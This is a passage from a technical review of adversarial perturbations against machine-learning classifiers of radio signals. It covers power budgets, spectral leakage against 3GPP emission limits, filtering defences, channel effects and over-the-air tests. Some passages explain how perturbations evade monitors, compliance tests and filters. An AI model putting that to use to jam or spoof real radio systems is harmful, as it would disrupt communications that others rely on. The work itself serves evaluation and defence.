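With an excess bandwidth (roll-off) of 0.35, the signal in the running example fills about 17% of the sampled band. An ideal filter of that width passes the whole signal but only 17% of the power of a spectrally flat perturbation, so the PSR drops by 7.7 dB, from −20 to −27.7 dB. An eavesdropper that doesn't know the exact bandwidth might use a filter twice as wide, which would lower the PSR only to −24.7 dB.

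| Spectrum of the perturbation | PSR before the filter | PSR after an ideal filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the signal's band | −20 dB | −20 dB |
| Flat across the sampled band | −20 dB | −27.7 dB |
| Entirely in a neighbouring channel | −20 dB | nothing left |

The energy detector described earlier has to decode the message and subtract the signal before it can measure what remains. A monitor can skip both steps by watching only the empty 83% of the sampled band, which the receiver discards. If the monitor knows the noise power, it needs about 2,900 samples (23 bursts) to detect the flat perturbation with 1% false alarms and 1% misses. The energy detector needs 2,400 samples if it subtracts the signal perfectly.

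A perturbation confined to one neighbouring channel is even easier to find. It raises the power in that channel by 59%, or 2 dB, and the monitor does not need to know the noise power in advance because it can compare the channel with the empty ones beyond it.

### Limits on leakage

If the transmitter itself emits the perturbation, the transmitter must also meet the limits on power outside its channel. Mobile standards set several such limits, and the running example meets one but fails another.

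The occupied bandwidth is the width that contains 99% of the transmitted power. 3GPP's *6.5 Output RF spectrum emissions*, part of the Release 17 standard for 5G handsets, requires it to be smaller than the channel. In the running example, only about 0.8% of the power lies outside the signal's band, so the flat perturbation doesn't push the occupied bandwidth beyond that band. With a stronger perturbation, at a PSR of −17 dB, the occupied bandwidth would jump to about half of the sampled band.

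The adjacent-channel leakage ratio (ACLR) is a stricter test. It divides the power in the transmitter's own channel by the power that leaks into a neighbouring one, so a higher ratio means less leakage. The flat perturbation puts 17% of its power, or 0.0017, into a neighbouring channel as wide as the signal. The signal's power is 1, so the ACLR is 27.7 dB.

The base-station figures below are 3GPP's 5G limits, as published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in *Unwanted emission characteristics of base stations using the terrestrial radio interface* (2026). They include an allowance for measurement error. The handset figures are from 3GPP's Release 17 standard, which groups handsets into classes by maximum power.

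| Transmitter | Minimum ACLR | Shortfall of the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Base station, channels of 5 to 20 MHz | 44.2 dB | 16.5 dB |
| Base station, channels of 25 to 100 MHz | 43.8 dB | 16.1 dB |
| Base station in bands n96 and n102, nearest channel | 35 dB | 7.3 dB |
| Handset, power class 1 | 37 dB | 9.3 dB |
| Handset, power class 3 | 30 dB | 2.3 dB |

The example fails all of these limits. To meet the 44.2 dB limit, a flat perturbation would need a PSR of about −36.5 dB or lower, even if the transmitter's hardware leaked nothing. The example is more than 16 dB too strong for the neighbouring channel, but its EVM is only about 3.5%, well inside the 8% that a base station may have for 64QAM. A tester who checked only the EVM would therefore approve the perturbation.

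Very weak transmitters can comply without meeting the ratio, because ITU also lists absolute limits and a base station needs to meet only the more lenient of the two. For the smallest class of base station, the absolute limit is −32 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) per megahertz. The running example would meet that limit only if the signal itself were weaker than about 0.4 milliwatts per megahertz.

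Handsets must also stay below an emission mask, a set of power limits that vary with distance in frequency from the channel. Suppose a handset sends a signal shaped like the running example at 23 dBm (0.2 watts) in a 20 MHz channel. The flat perturbation then adds about −17.7 dBm per megahertz on either side. The 3GPP mask allows −10 or −13 dBm per megahertz over most of the first 20 MHz beyond the channel edge, but only −25 dBm per megahertz over the next 5 MHz. The perturbation meets the limits near the channel but exceeds them by about 7 dB farther out, so a plot of only the signal and the frequencies closest to it could miss the violation.

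These limits define "looks like an ordinary transmission" in terms of quantities a laboratory can measure. They don't constrain perturbations inside the signal's band, and a transmission that meets them may still be noticed, because a monitor may be more sensitive than a compliance test.

### When protecting the message widens the spectrum

A search that considers only the message tends to push power outside the signal's band. DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020) examined this side effect in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*. They used the transmitter-side neural network described earlier against a classifier that distinguished five modulations, from BPSK to 64QAM.

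They first trained one network only to protect the message and another only to keep the perturbation weak. For QPSK at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, the two networks gave similar bit error rates and classifier accuracy but very different spectra, a difference those two measures alone would have missed. The network trained for low power produced a perturbation that resembled a weaker copy of the signal. The one trained to protect the message produced a jagged spectrum in the main lobe, the central peak that holds most of the signal's power, and put substantial power in the side lobes around it.

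Some side-lobe power returned once the network also had to fool the classifier, so low power was no longer enough. DelVecchio and colleagues therefore replaced the power term in training with a spectral term, which compares the Fourier transforms of the perturbation and the clean signal. Scoring this comparison with the mean squared error improved the spectrum only slightly. The Huber loss, which gives less weight to large differences, moved the perturbation much more clearly into the signal's band.

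This improvement came with a much higher bit error rate for the Huber loss than for the mean squared error, given the same balance between the training goals. Giving the message more weight reduced the errors and changed the spectrum little, but the classifier then recognized the modulation more often. Because a perturbation that does well on one of these measures may do poorly on another, an evaluation should report the bit error rate, the spectrum and how often the classifier recognizes the modulation for the same perturbation.

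The spectral term mixes the shape of the spectrum with its size, which weakens it as a measure. Taken literally, the mean squared error is lowest when the perturbation is identical to the signal. Such a perturbation would have a PSR of 0 dB, but it would only double the signal's amplitude, which doesn't disturb QPSK decoding. This may be why the bit error rate approached the theoretical curve for a clean signal when the mean squared error was the only training goal. A good spectral score therefore can't replace a limit on power.

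DelVecchio and colleagues judged success mainly by looking at plots of power spectral density. They acknowledge that this may show whether a human operator would notice the perturbation but not whether a detection program would, and they leave that test to later work. Summing over parts of the same curve would give the share of the perturbation's power inside the signal's band and the leakage into the next channel. Either measure would let a reader compare the two versions without judging by eye.

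They also point out that their eavesdropper oversamples the signal, as earlier studies had assumed. Oversampling leaves a wide empty band where a perturbation can affect the classifier without disturbing the message. About 83% of the sampled band is empty at 8 samples per symbol, compared with about a third at 2. A perturbation that seems harmless to the message at the higher rate may not fit in the empty band at the lower rate.

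### Requiring equal bandwidth

In *Securing Physical Layer Passband Signals Via Machine Learning*, McClintick (2021) proposes that the perturbation should have the same bandwidth as the signal. McClintick calls out-of-band power "doubly wasteful" because the intended receiver filters out power that could have strengthened the message, and a competent eavesdropper also filters it out, so it doesn't help to hide the modulation.

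McClintick tested the idea on simulated QPSK, with noise as strong as the signal (an Es/N0 of 0 dB) and a filter in front of the classifier. At equal perturbation power, FGSM perturbations that met the bandwidth limit most reduced the classifier's precision (the share of signals given a label that really have that modulation). The limit made the perturbation less visible outside the band and more harmful to the classifier, so a clean spectrum is not a reliable sign of safety.

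The tests also included perturbations that could only reinforce the signal. This restriction set many of their values to zero, leaving something like a train of spikes. Sharp spikes spread over a wide range of frequencies, so the filter reduced the effect of these perturbations more than that of ordinary FGSM. Restricting a perturbation in time can undo a restriction in frequency, so a tester should measure the spectrum after applying every other limit.

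McClintick reports slightly fewer bit errors with the bandwidth limit than without it, whereas DelVecchio and colleagues found that moving a perturbation into the band increased errors. McClintick attributes the drop to the receiver's filter no longer removing the perturbation's energy. That makes sense if the perturbation reinforces the signal. With any other kind, energy that passes through the filter should normally cause more errors, so the effect needs to be checked for each type of perturbation.

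### A small loss of power and a large loss of effect

Wen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a power ratio, even one measured in the right band, can poorly predict how much harm a perturbation does. They trained a classifier on 26 modulations from the public HisarMod2019.1 dataset and tested it on signals with an SNR of 18 dB. Each example had 1,024 complex samples. All the perturbations had a PSR of −20 dB before filtering.

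The sampling rate was 200 kHz and the filter was 135 kHz wide. At 2 samples per symbol and a roll-off of 0.35, the signal fills 67.5% of the sampled band, which is exactly the filter's 135 kHz. A perturbation with a flat spectrum would lose 1.7 dB to this filter.

Wen and colleagues compared four standard methods with their own, which keeps the perturbation in the signal's band and changes only part of the waveform. The fooling rate is the share of signals whose label changed, among those the classifier originally labelled correctly.

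| Method | Fooling rate without filter | Fooling rate with filter | Change in PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% | −1.59 dB |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% | −1.38 dB |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.0% | 45.3% | −1.25 dB |
| Minimal power | 92.6% | 44.1% | −1.47 dB |
| Band-limited | 92.8% | 90.2% | −0.27 dB |

The filter reduced the power of the four standard perturbations, relative to the signal, by between a quarter and a third, and their effect by more than half. After filtering, the FGSM perturbation was 1.3 dB weaker than the band-limited one, but its fooling rate was less than half as high. The difference in power seems too small to explain the difference in fooling rate.

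The classifier may have been especially sensitive to frequencies outside the signal's band, where clean signals have little power and even a small perturbation is a large relative change. Alternatively, the filter may have disrupted a pattern that fooled the classifier only when intact. Two further tests would help to distinguish these explanations. The first would strengthen each standard perturbation by about 1.5 dB, so that its in-band PSR returned to −20 dB, and measure how much of the fooling rate came back. The second would add only the out-of-band part of the perturbation to an unfiltered signal.

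The size of the effect is uncertain because Wen and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on clean signals, with or without the filter, or say whether they trained it on filtered signals. If the filter alone changes some labels, it accounts for part of the remaining 41% to 45%, and the perturbations' own effect is even smaller than the table suggests. Passing clean signals, and signals with random noise at the same PSR, through the same filter would separate the filter's effect from that of the perturbations.

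The published in-band ratios also have the wrong sign. By Wen and colleagues' formula, a perturbation weaker than the signal has a negative value in decibels, but their table prints positive values, from 20.27 to 21.59 dB. The largest would give the perturbation about 144 times the signal's power. The listed changes in PSR make sense only if the values are −20.27 to −21.59 dB. The error reverses the ranking, so the band-limited perturbation has the lowest printed number even though its in-band PSR is the highest.

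The in-band PSR helps to show whether a perturbation survives filtering. Wen and colleagues interpret a higher value as stronger concealment, but power that passes the filter reaches any monitor behind it as well as the classifier, so the monitor has more to detect. At a fixed total power, a higher in-band PSR does mean less power for someone watching the neighbouring frequencies.

They repeated the band-limited test with four types of filter at widths of 135, 145 and 155 kHz, and the fooling rate stayed between 87.9% and 90.2%. They give no such results for the standard methods, so it is unclear how quickly those perturbations regain their effect as the filter widens. That would be useful to know because an eavesdropper may have to guess the signal's bandwidth.

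### How much protection a filter gives

In their study of filtered randomized smoothing, Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between power and harm on RML2016.10a. They applied a low-pass filter with a gradual cut-off and measured how much power remained.

| Modulation | Signal power kept | Perturbation power kept | Change in PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −1.75 dB | −3.83 dB | −2.1 dB |
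| QPSK | −1.59 dB | −3.37 dB | −1.8 dB |
| 64QAM | −1.63 dB | −2.51 dB | −0.9 dB |
| Four-level amplitude modulation (PAM4) | −1.65 dB | −1.77 dB | −0.1 dB |
| Single-sideband AM | −9.79 dB | −2.99 dB | +6.8 dB |

The filter lowered the PSR by only 1.3 dB on average for ten of the eleven modulations, but training the classifier on filtered signals raised its accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks by about 20% on average. Part of that gain may come from the retraining itself, so this comparison, like Wen and colleagues', doesn't isolate the effect of the lost power. Still, in both experiments, accuracy changed substantially alongside changes of one or two decibels.

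Single-sideband AM, an analog scheme that transmits on only one side of the carrier frequency, was the exception. The filter removed about 90% of the signal but only half of the perturbation, which made the PSR much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the filter is symmetric. Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because a symmetric filter removes only the part of a one-sided signal that is beyond the cut-off, so most of the power in these examples must have been at high frequencies. An average over all modulations would hide this case, so filter tests should report each modulation separately.

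The cut-off also has to suit the signal. Zhang and colleagues found that a very narrow filter reduced accuracy because too little of the signal remained to identify, while a wide one let the perturbation through and gave no benefit. They chose a cut-off at about 16% of the sampling rate. The signal in the running example ends at about 8%, so this leaves a good deal of room on either side.

Filtering worked better when they applied it in both training and testing than in testing alone. The filter itself can evidently make a classifier trained on unfiltered signals less accurate, so the missing clean accuracy in Wen and colleagues' experiment matters.

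These gains apply to FGSM and PGD perturbations whose power extended well beyond the signal's band. Filtering barely weakened the band-limited perturbation in Wen and colleagues' tests, so a defence that depends on filtering could fail against it. A robustness test of a filtered classifier should therefore include perturbations confined to the passband.

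## Checking the budget after the radio channel and receiver hardware

Before a transmitted perturbation reaches the receiver's filter, it passes through an amplifier, an antenna and the radio channel, each of which can change its strength or shape. The same budget in decibels is therefore a different limit depending on whether it is set at the attacker's antenna, the receiver's antenna or the model's input.

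### From transmitted to received power

Suppose a transmitter sends x and a separate device, the emitter, sends δ. The receiving antenna picks up

r = h_t·x + h_a·δ + n,

where h_t and h_a are the complex gains of the two channels. If the transmit powers are P_t and P_a, the signal arrives with power |h_t|²P_t and the perturbation with |h_a|²P_a, so

received PSR = (P_a / P_t) · (|h_a|² / |h_t|²).

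In decibels, the received PSR is the transmitted PSR plus the difference between the two channel gains. If the transmitter itself adds the perturbation, h_a equals h_t and the channel cancels out.

An emitter whose channel is 10 dB weaker than the transmitter's needs 10 dB more transmit power to produce the same received PSR. To deliver the −20 dB of the running example, it has to transmit at −10 dB relative to the transmitter. A monitor closer to the emitter can detect this extra power, but the attacked receiver cannot. The table assumes an SNR of 10 dB at every location.

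| Location | PSR | PNR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked receiver | −20 dB | −10 dB |
| Monitor with equally strong channels from both devices | −10 dB | 0 dB |
| Monitor whose channel from the emitter is 10 dB stronger | 0 dB | 10 dB |

By the earlier estimate, an energy detector needs about 2,400 samples to find this perturbation at the attacked receiver and about 40 at the monitor with equally strong channels.

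The perturbation has a PSR of −10 dB when it leaves the emitter and −20 dB at the receiving antenna. If its spectrum is flat, an ideal receiver filter then lowers the PSR to −27.7 dB at the model's input.

Fading makes the received PSR uncertain. In Rayleigh fading, a common model for places with many reflections and no dominant direct path, the channel's power gain is at least 9.8 dB below its average 10% of the time. If the signal's own channel is steady, an emitter that can't measure its channel must aim for an average received PSR of about −10 dB to reach at least −20 dB 90% of the time. The PSR will then exceed −12 dB half the time. A limit on received power should therefore be stated with a probability unless the emitter can measure its channel.

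### Perturbations designed without the channel

The channel also rotates the perturbation's phase. For a linear model, a phase error of θ multiplies the perturbation's effect by cos θ. An error of 60 degrees halves the effect, as a 6 dB power loss would, although the received power is unchanged.

Kim and colleagues simulated both effects on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. They limited the energy of the transmitted perturbation and assumed it arrived synchronized with the signal. At low PNRs, a perturbation designed without regard to the channel left the classifier about as accurate as with no attack. Perturbations designed for the known channel reduced accuracy significantly under the same limit.

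How the emitter distributed its energy across samples also mattered. One version divided each sample of the perturbation by that sample's channel gain so that the perturbation would arrive in its intended shape. It did much worse than a version that put more energy where the channel was strong. Dividing by the gain puts most of the energy into the samples where the channel is weakest. If 128 gains fade independently and the intended perturbation has a constant magnitude, the first version typically arrives with about a sixth of the energy of an unadjusted perturbation, and the second with about twice as much as the unadjusted one. Two perturbations with the same transmitted energy budget can therefore differ by almost 11 dB at the receiver.

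Giving each sample its own channel gain is a questionable model of a real channel. At 8 samples per symbol, independent gains mean the channel changes eight times during every symbol, but most channels stay nearly constant over many symbols. A constant channel only scales and rotates the perturbation, so the penalty for ignoring the channel could be quite different.

Kim and colleagues also plot accuracy against PNR without saying whether they mean transmitted or received power. Their PNR values can't be used as a budget until that is settled. Their emitter is ten reference distances from the receiver, with a path-loss exponent of 2.7. Exponents of this size normally apply to power, which would give a loss of 27 dB, but their formula applies the exponent to amplitude, which gives 54 dB.

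Kim and colleagues found that a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. A robustness result for one receiver is therefore little evidence of how another will perform, even in the same room. They also designed a single perturbation for both receivers by weighting the two channels. Equal weights worked best when the channels had the same statistics.

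Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the exact signal. An attacker who knew the exact channel and built a reusable perturbation from 40 recorded signals did more damage than one who tailored the perturbation to the signal but knew only the channel's statistics. An evaluation should state separately the attacker's assumed knowledge of the signal, the channel and the model.

### Substitute models trained in another place

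An attacker without access to the target model can train a substitute, or surrogate, model and hope that perturbations designed for it also work on the target. In image research, both models can learn from the same pictures, but two radios in different places receive different versions of the same transmission, so the surrogate and the target have different training data.

*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulates a radio that transmits only when its classifier labels the channel as free. A background device sends a QPSK signal, and the attacker tries to make the classifier label it as noise. The classifier and the attacker's surrogate model each take 16 I/Q samples as input.

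In one set of tests, the attacker stayed at the same distance from the background device but moved away from the target, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the distance between those two. As it moved away, it needed more power, as the received-power equation predicts. Tripling the distance raises the required power by 13 dB if the exponent of 2.7 applies to power.

The attack's success rate rose with the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) up to a point and then fell, because a perturbation meant to make a signal look like noise becomes a conspicuous signal itself when it is too strong. Testing only at the maximum allowed power could therefore make this classifier look more robust than it is, so tests need to cover the whole range up to the limit.

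In the other set, the attacker stayed close to the target and moved away from the background device. The peak success rate fell as the surrogate's training signals got weaker. An attacker at half the target's distance from the device did better than one at the same distance as the target, even though the second attacker's training data had the same statistics as the target's. Cleaner training data apparently helped more than matching statistics. Using a different network design for the surrogate made almost no difference.

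In most of these tests, the attacker still knew the exact signal at the target and the channel to it. When Kim and colleagues had the attacker use the signal it received instead of the target's, attack success dropped further. Saini and colleagues' test on unseen channels, described earlier, also removes some of this knowledge for attacks on neural receivers.

### Small errors in time and frequency

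Flowers and colleagues tested perturbations that travel with the signal, so the channel gains cancel. They computed a perturbation for each window of 128 samples, then started the classifier's window a few samples late. At an Es/Ej of 12 dB, a delay of four samples raised the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Delays longer than one symbol (eight samples) had little additional effect.

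A four-sample delay is half a symbol and 3% of the window, so the classifier still received nearly all of the perturbation's energy, and the PSR did not change. The delay only moved the perturbation relative to the network's inputs. Such a delay is almost unavoidable in practice, because an eavesdropper has to estimate when a transmission starts.

An error in the receiver's estimate of the carrier frequency had a similar effect. Flowers and colleagues used a classifier trained to tolerate frequency offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate. An offset of 0.1%, the smallest they tested, raised its accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10 percentage points. Over 128 samples, that offset rotates the signal's phase by 46 degrees. The improvement appeared at Es/N0 values of both 10 and 20 dB.

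Measuring a perturbation designed for exact alignment therefore overstates the harm it would do to an eavesdropper's classifier over the air. But misalignment doesn't necessarily make a classifier safe. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) includes separate channels for the signal and the perturbation, and a time lag between them, with shifts by whole windows and by fractions of a window. It reports that low-power perturbations still reduced accuracy significantly.

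Unless they specify otherwise, their SNR refers to the path from the transmitter to the attacker, not the path to the receiver under attack. Adding this SNR to the PSR therefore gives the receiver's PNR only if both paths have the same SNR.

### Tests with real radios

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) sent perturbed signals between two software-defined radios, which do most of their signal processing in software. The radios were 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart, and one extra test at 16 feet had no direct line of sight. The perturbations were reusable, so the transmitter only had to add stored samples to its signal.

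Moving from simulation to a real 4-foot link lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on perturbed ones. As the distance then quadrupled, the received signal lost 11.8 dB, close to the 12 dB expected in free space, and accuracy changed by less than 1%.

The received-power equation predicts this stability, because the signal and the perturbation left the same antenna and travelled through the same channel, so their ratio stayed constant. The original signals also had SNRs above 25 dB. The test shows that the perturbations survive real radio hardware and a short indoor channel, but it doesn't show how they would perform near the limit of a link's range. In Sandler and colleagues' simulations, the reusable perturbations lost their advantage over ordinary noise as channel noise increased, while PGD perturbations tailored to each signal still did harm at a PNR of 0 dB.

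A cable between the radios synchronized their clocks, which removed the frequency offset that weakened the perturbations in Flowers and colleagues' simulations. The link used 10 MHz of bandwidth at 5 GHz. If the sample rate was also 10 MHz, the 0.1% offset in those simulations would equal a clock error of only two parts per million. An obvious next step would be to repeat the experiment without the cable.

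Sandler and colleagues also measured bit errors for 16 modulations at a PSR of −14 dB. Averaged over the modulations, the perturbation raised the bit error rate by less than 1% compared with Gaussian noise of equal power. They take this as support for using such perturbations in real systems, but the comparison is with a noisy signal rather than a clean one. A PSR of −14 dB is also above the level at which a perturbation can push every 64QAM symbol to a decision boundary. In addition, the receiver found its timing and phase by comparing the recording with the transmitted signal, which an ordinary receiver doesn't have.

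In a further test, one radio sent the perturbation while the other sent and received the signal through separate antennas, with a random delay between the two transmissions. The perturbation was only moderately less effective, which is the best evidence here that a separate emitter can work. Sandler and colleagues don't give the received PSR for this arrangement, so the result can't be turned into a power budget.

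*Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022) studied transmitter identification in a 2,240-square-foot office (about 208 square metres) with antennas hanging from the ceiling. The researchers trained a neural network to distinguish five radios of the same model sending identical Wi-Fi signals, and it was right 59% of the time. They then used five other radios to try to impersonate the originals.

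| What the impostor transmitted | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Its own signal | 20% |
| A recording of the original radio | 30% |
| A signal altered by a learned filter | 79% |
| The same method with a longer filter and a looser limit | 97% |

With five radios, guessing would give 20%. The poor result for recordings shows how much can change between one antenna and another. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the poor result to the channel, but the receiver had already corrected for the channel before classification. A replayed recording also carries imperfections from the eavesdropper's receiver and the impostor's transmitter, which are the kind the network had learned to recognize.

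The network matched the filtered signals to the radios 97% of the time, compared with 59% for the genuine radios' own signals. Restuccia and colleagues call the distortion minimal because a plot shows small displacements and the average filter coefficients stay below one. That limit is weak, since a single extra coefficient of 0.3 adds a delayed copy of the signal at a PSR of −10.5 dB. The receiver's channel correction may remove part of the change if the filter acts on the training symbols as well as the data, so reports of such tests should state which parts of the packet the filter altered.

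The simulations compare channels more cleanly. A modulation classifier's accuracy fell from 60% to 20% when the perturbation arrived without fading, and to 30% with fading at high SNR.

The 2020 version of *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, which has no radio testbed, caps both the energy of the transmitted waveform and the bit error rate at the receiver. These limits fit the distinction between transmitted and received budgets. Keeping them separate is useful because, once the channel is uncertain, meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other.

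The phrase "over the air" may also apply to only part of an experiment. *SATversary* (2025), a study of satellite fingerprinting, notes that one earlier project recorded its data with software-defined radios but introduced all the hardware imperfections in software and did not measure the effect of the radios themselves. It also reports that another attempt, which used real hardware at lower sample rates, had limited success.

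Researchers could answer some of these questions with newer testbeds. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) describes a 4G and 5G testbed in which a jammer transmits interference against a handset's uplink and the base station stores the resulting I/Q samples. Such a setup can measure the interference's received power directly.

In *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements* (2026), Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues collected 5G signals in a small laboratory, on a large office floor and outdoors at high mobility. Adapting a neural receiver to its site substantially reduced errors, and the gains carried over to other handsets and locations. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026) compared two neural receivers and a conventional one in a corridor, at one position with a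 line of sight and four without.

Both projects compare receivers on ordinary transmissions, so they don't measure adversarial robustness. Repeating Saini and colleagues' tests on such a link would show how much of the damage remains when the perturbation arrives over its own channel, from a transmitter with its own clock. It would also show whether a perturbation designed for a general receiver still works after that receiver is adapted to its site.

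### Gain control, converters and amplifiers

Automatic gain control multiplies the signal, perturbation and noise by the same factor, so it changes ε but not the PSR or PNR. In the running example, the perturbation makes the gain control reduce all amplitudes by only about 0.5%, but the effect would not be negligible at a PSR of 0 dB.

Flowers and colleagues don't measure the effect of the converter's precision, and software tests usually ignore it. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* keeps perturbations at the same precision as its clean signals, 15 to 17 decimal digits. A 12-bit converter distinguishes 4,096 levels, which is less than four decimal digits of precision.

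In the running example, suppose the converter covers −3 to 3 in both I and Q, with each limit about four standard deviations of the incoming values from zero. The perturbation changes each value by 0.0707. Rounding to the nearest level adds an error that behaves much like noise. Its total power across I and Q is one sixth of the squared step size.

| Converter | Step size | Rounding noise relative to the perturbation |
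|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.375 | +3.7 dB |
| 6 bits | 0.094 | −8.3 dB |
| 8 bits | 0.023 | −20.4 dB |
| 12 bits | 0.0015 | −44.5 dB |

With 6-bit quantization, the perturbation is smaller than one step, but rounding doesn't erase it. Channel noise moves each value by about 0.22, which is more than two steps, so even a small shift changes how often the value rounds to each level. The argument that a classifier can ignore changes smaller than one step works for a noiseless image, but it doesn't apply here because the radio signal is noisy.

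A strong transmission on a neighbouring frequency can make the converter's precision matter again. If it passes through the front end with 40 dB more power than the signal, the gain control has to scale everything down to fit the converter's range. The 12-bit converter's steps then become about 95 times as large relative to the signal, and the rounding noise rises to about 5 dB below the perturbation.

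Amplifier distortion depends on where the perturbation enters. If the transmitter adds it, the amplifier processes the signal and the perturbation together. In a simple model, distortion reduces the output by an amount proportional to the cube of the input. At the amplitude where the signal loses 1 dB, a small change to the signal's amplitude loses 3.4 dB and a small change to its phase loses 1 dB, so only the amplitude change becomes weaker relative to the signal, by 2.4 dB. A separate emitter's amplifier handles only the perturbation, so its distortion depends on the perturbation's peaks.

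### What a test at the model's input can prove

Many results in this field come from adding perturbations directly to stored samples. These tests measure worst-case sensitivity, which is whether a change of a given size at a given point in the receiver can cause the model to make an error.

Suppose the channel and front end are linear and together increase a perturbation's norm by at most a factor g. A model that withstands every perturbation of norm ε or less at its input will then also withstand every transmitted perturbation of norm ε/g or less. Showing that the model withstands every such perturbation at its input requires a proof, such as one that gives a certified radius.

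A perturbation that succeeds at the input can still fail over the air if it needs a precise phase, exact timing or a shape that no transmitter could deliver. Saini and colleagues, for example, assume perfect synchronization in time and frequency.

Using recorded signals doesn't by itself show how a receiver would process a perturbed transmission. Ma and colleagues used transmissions from ten real devices of LoRa, a low-power radio system, and misled a classifier on 81.7% of packets with almost no prior knowledge of the system. This is strong evidence that the classifier is sensitive to perturbations, even those designed by an attacker who has never seen it. But they processed the signal and the perturbation separately and then added the results, whereas a real receiver would synchronize, rescale and correct the frequency of the combined signal. Those steps depend on their input, so the outcome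 could differ even if the perturbation arrived at the antenna exactly as planned.

To support a claim that a perturbation can feasibly be transmitted, a researcher has to send it from a real antenna or through a realistic simulation of the whole path, in which it has its own channel, delay and frequency offset. The researcher should report the transmitted power, the received PSR and PNR, the PSR at the model's input, and how often the attack succeeds across many channels.
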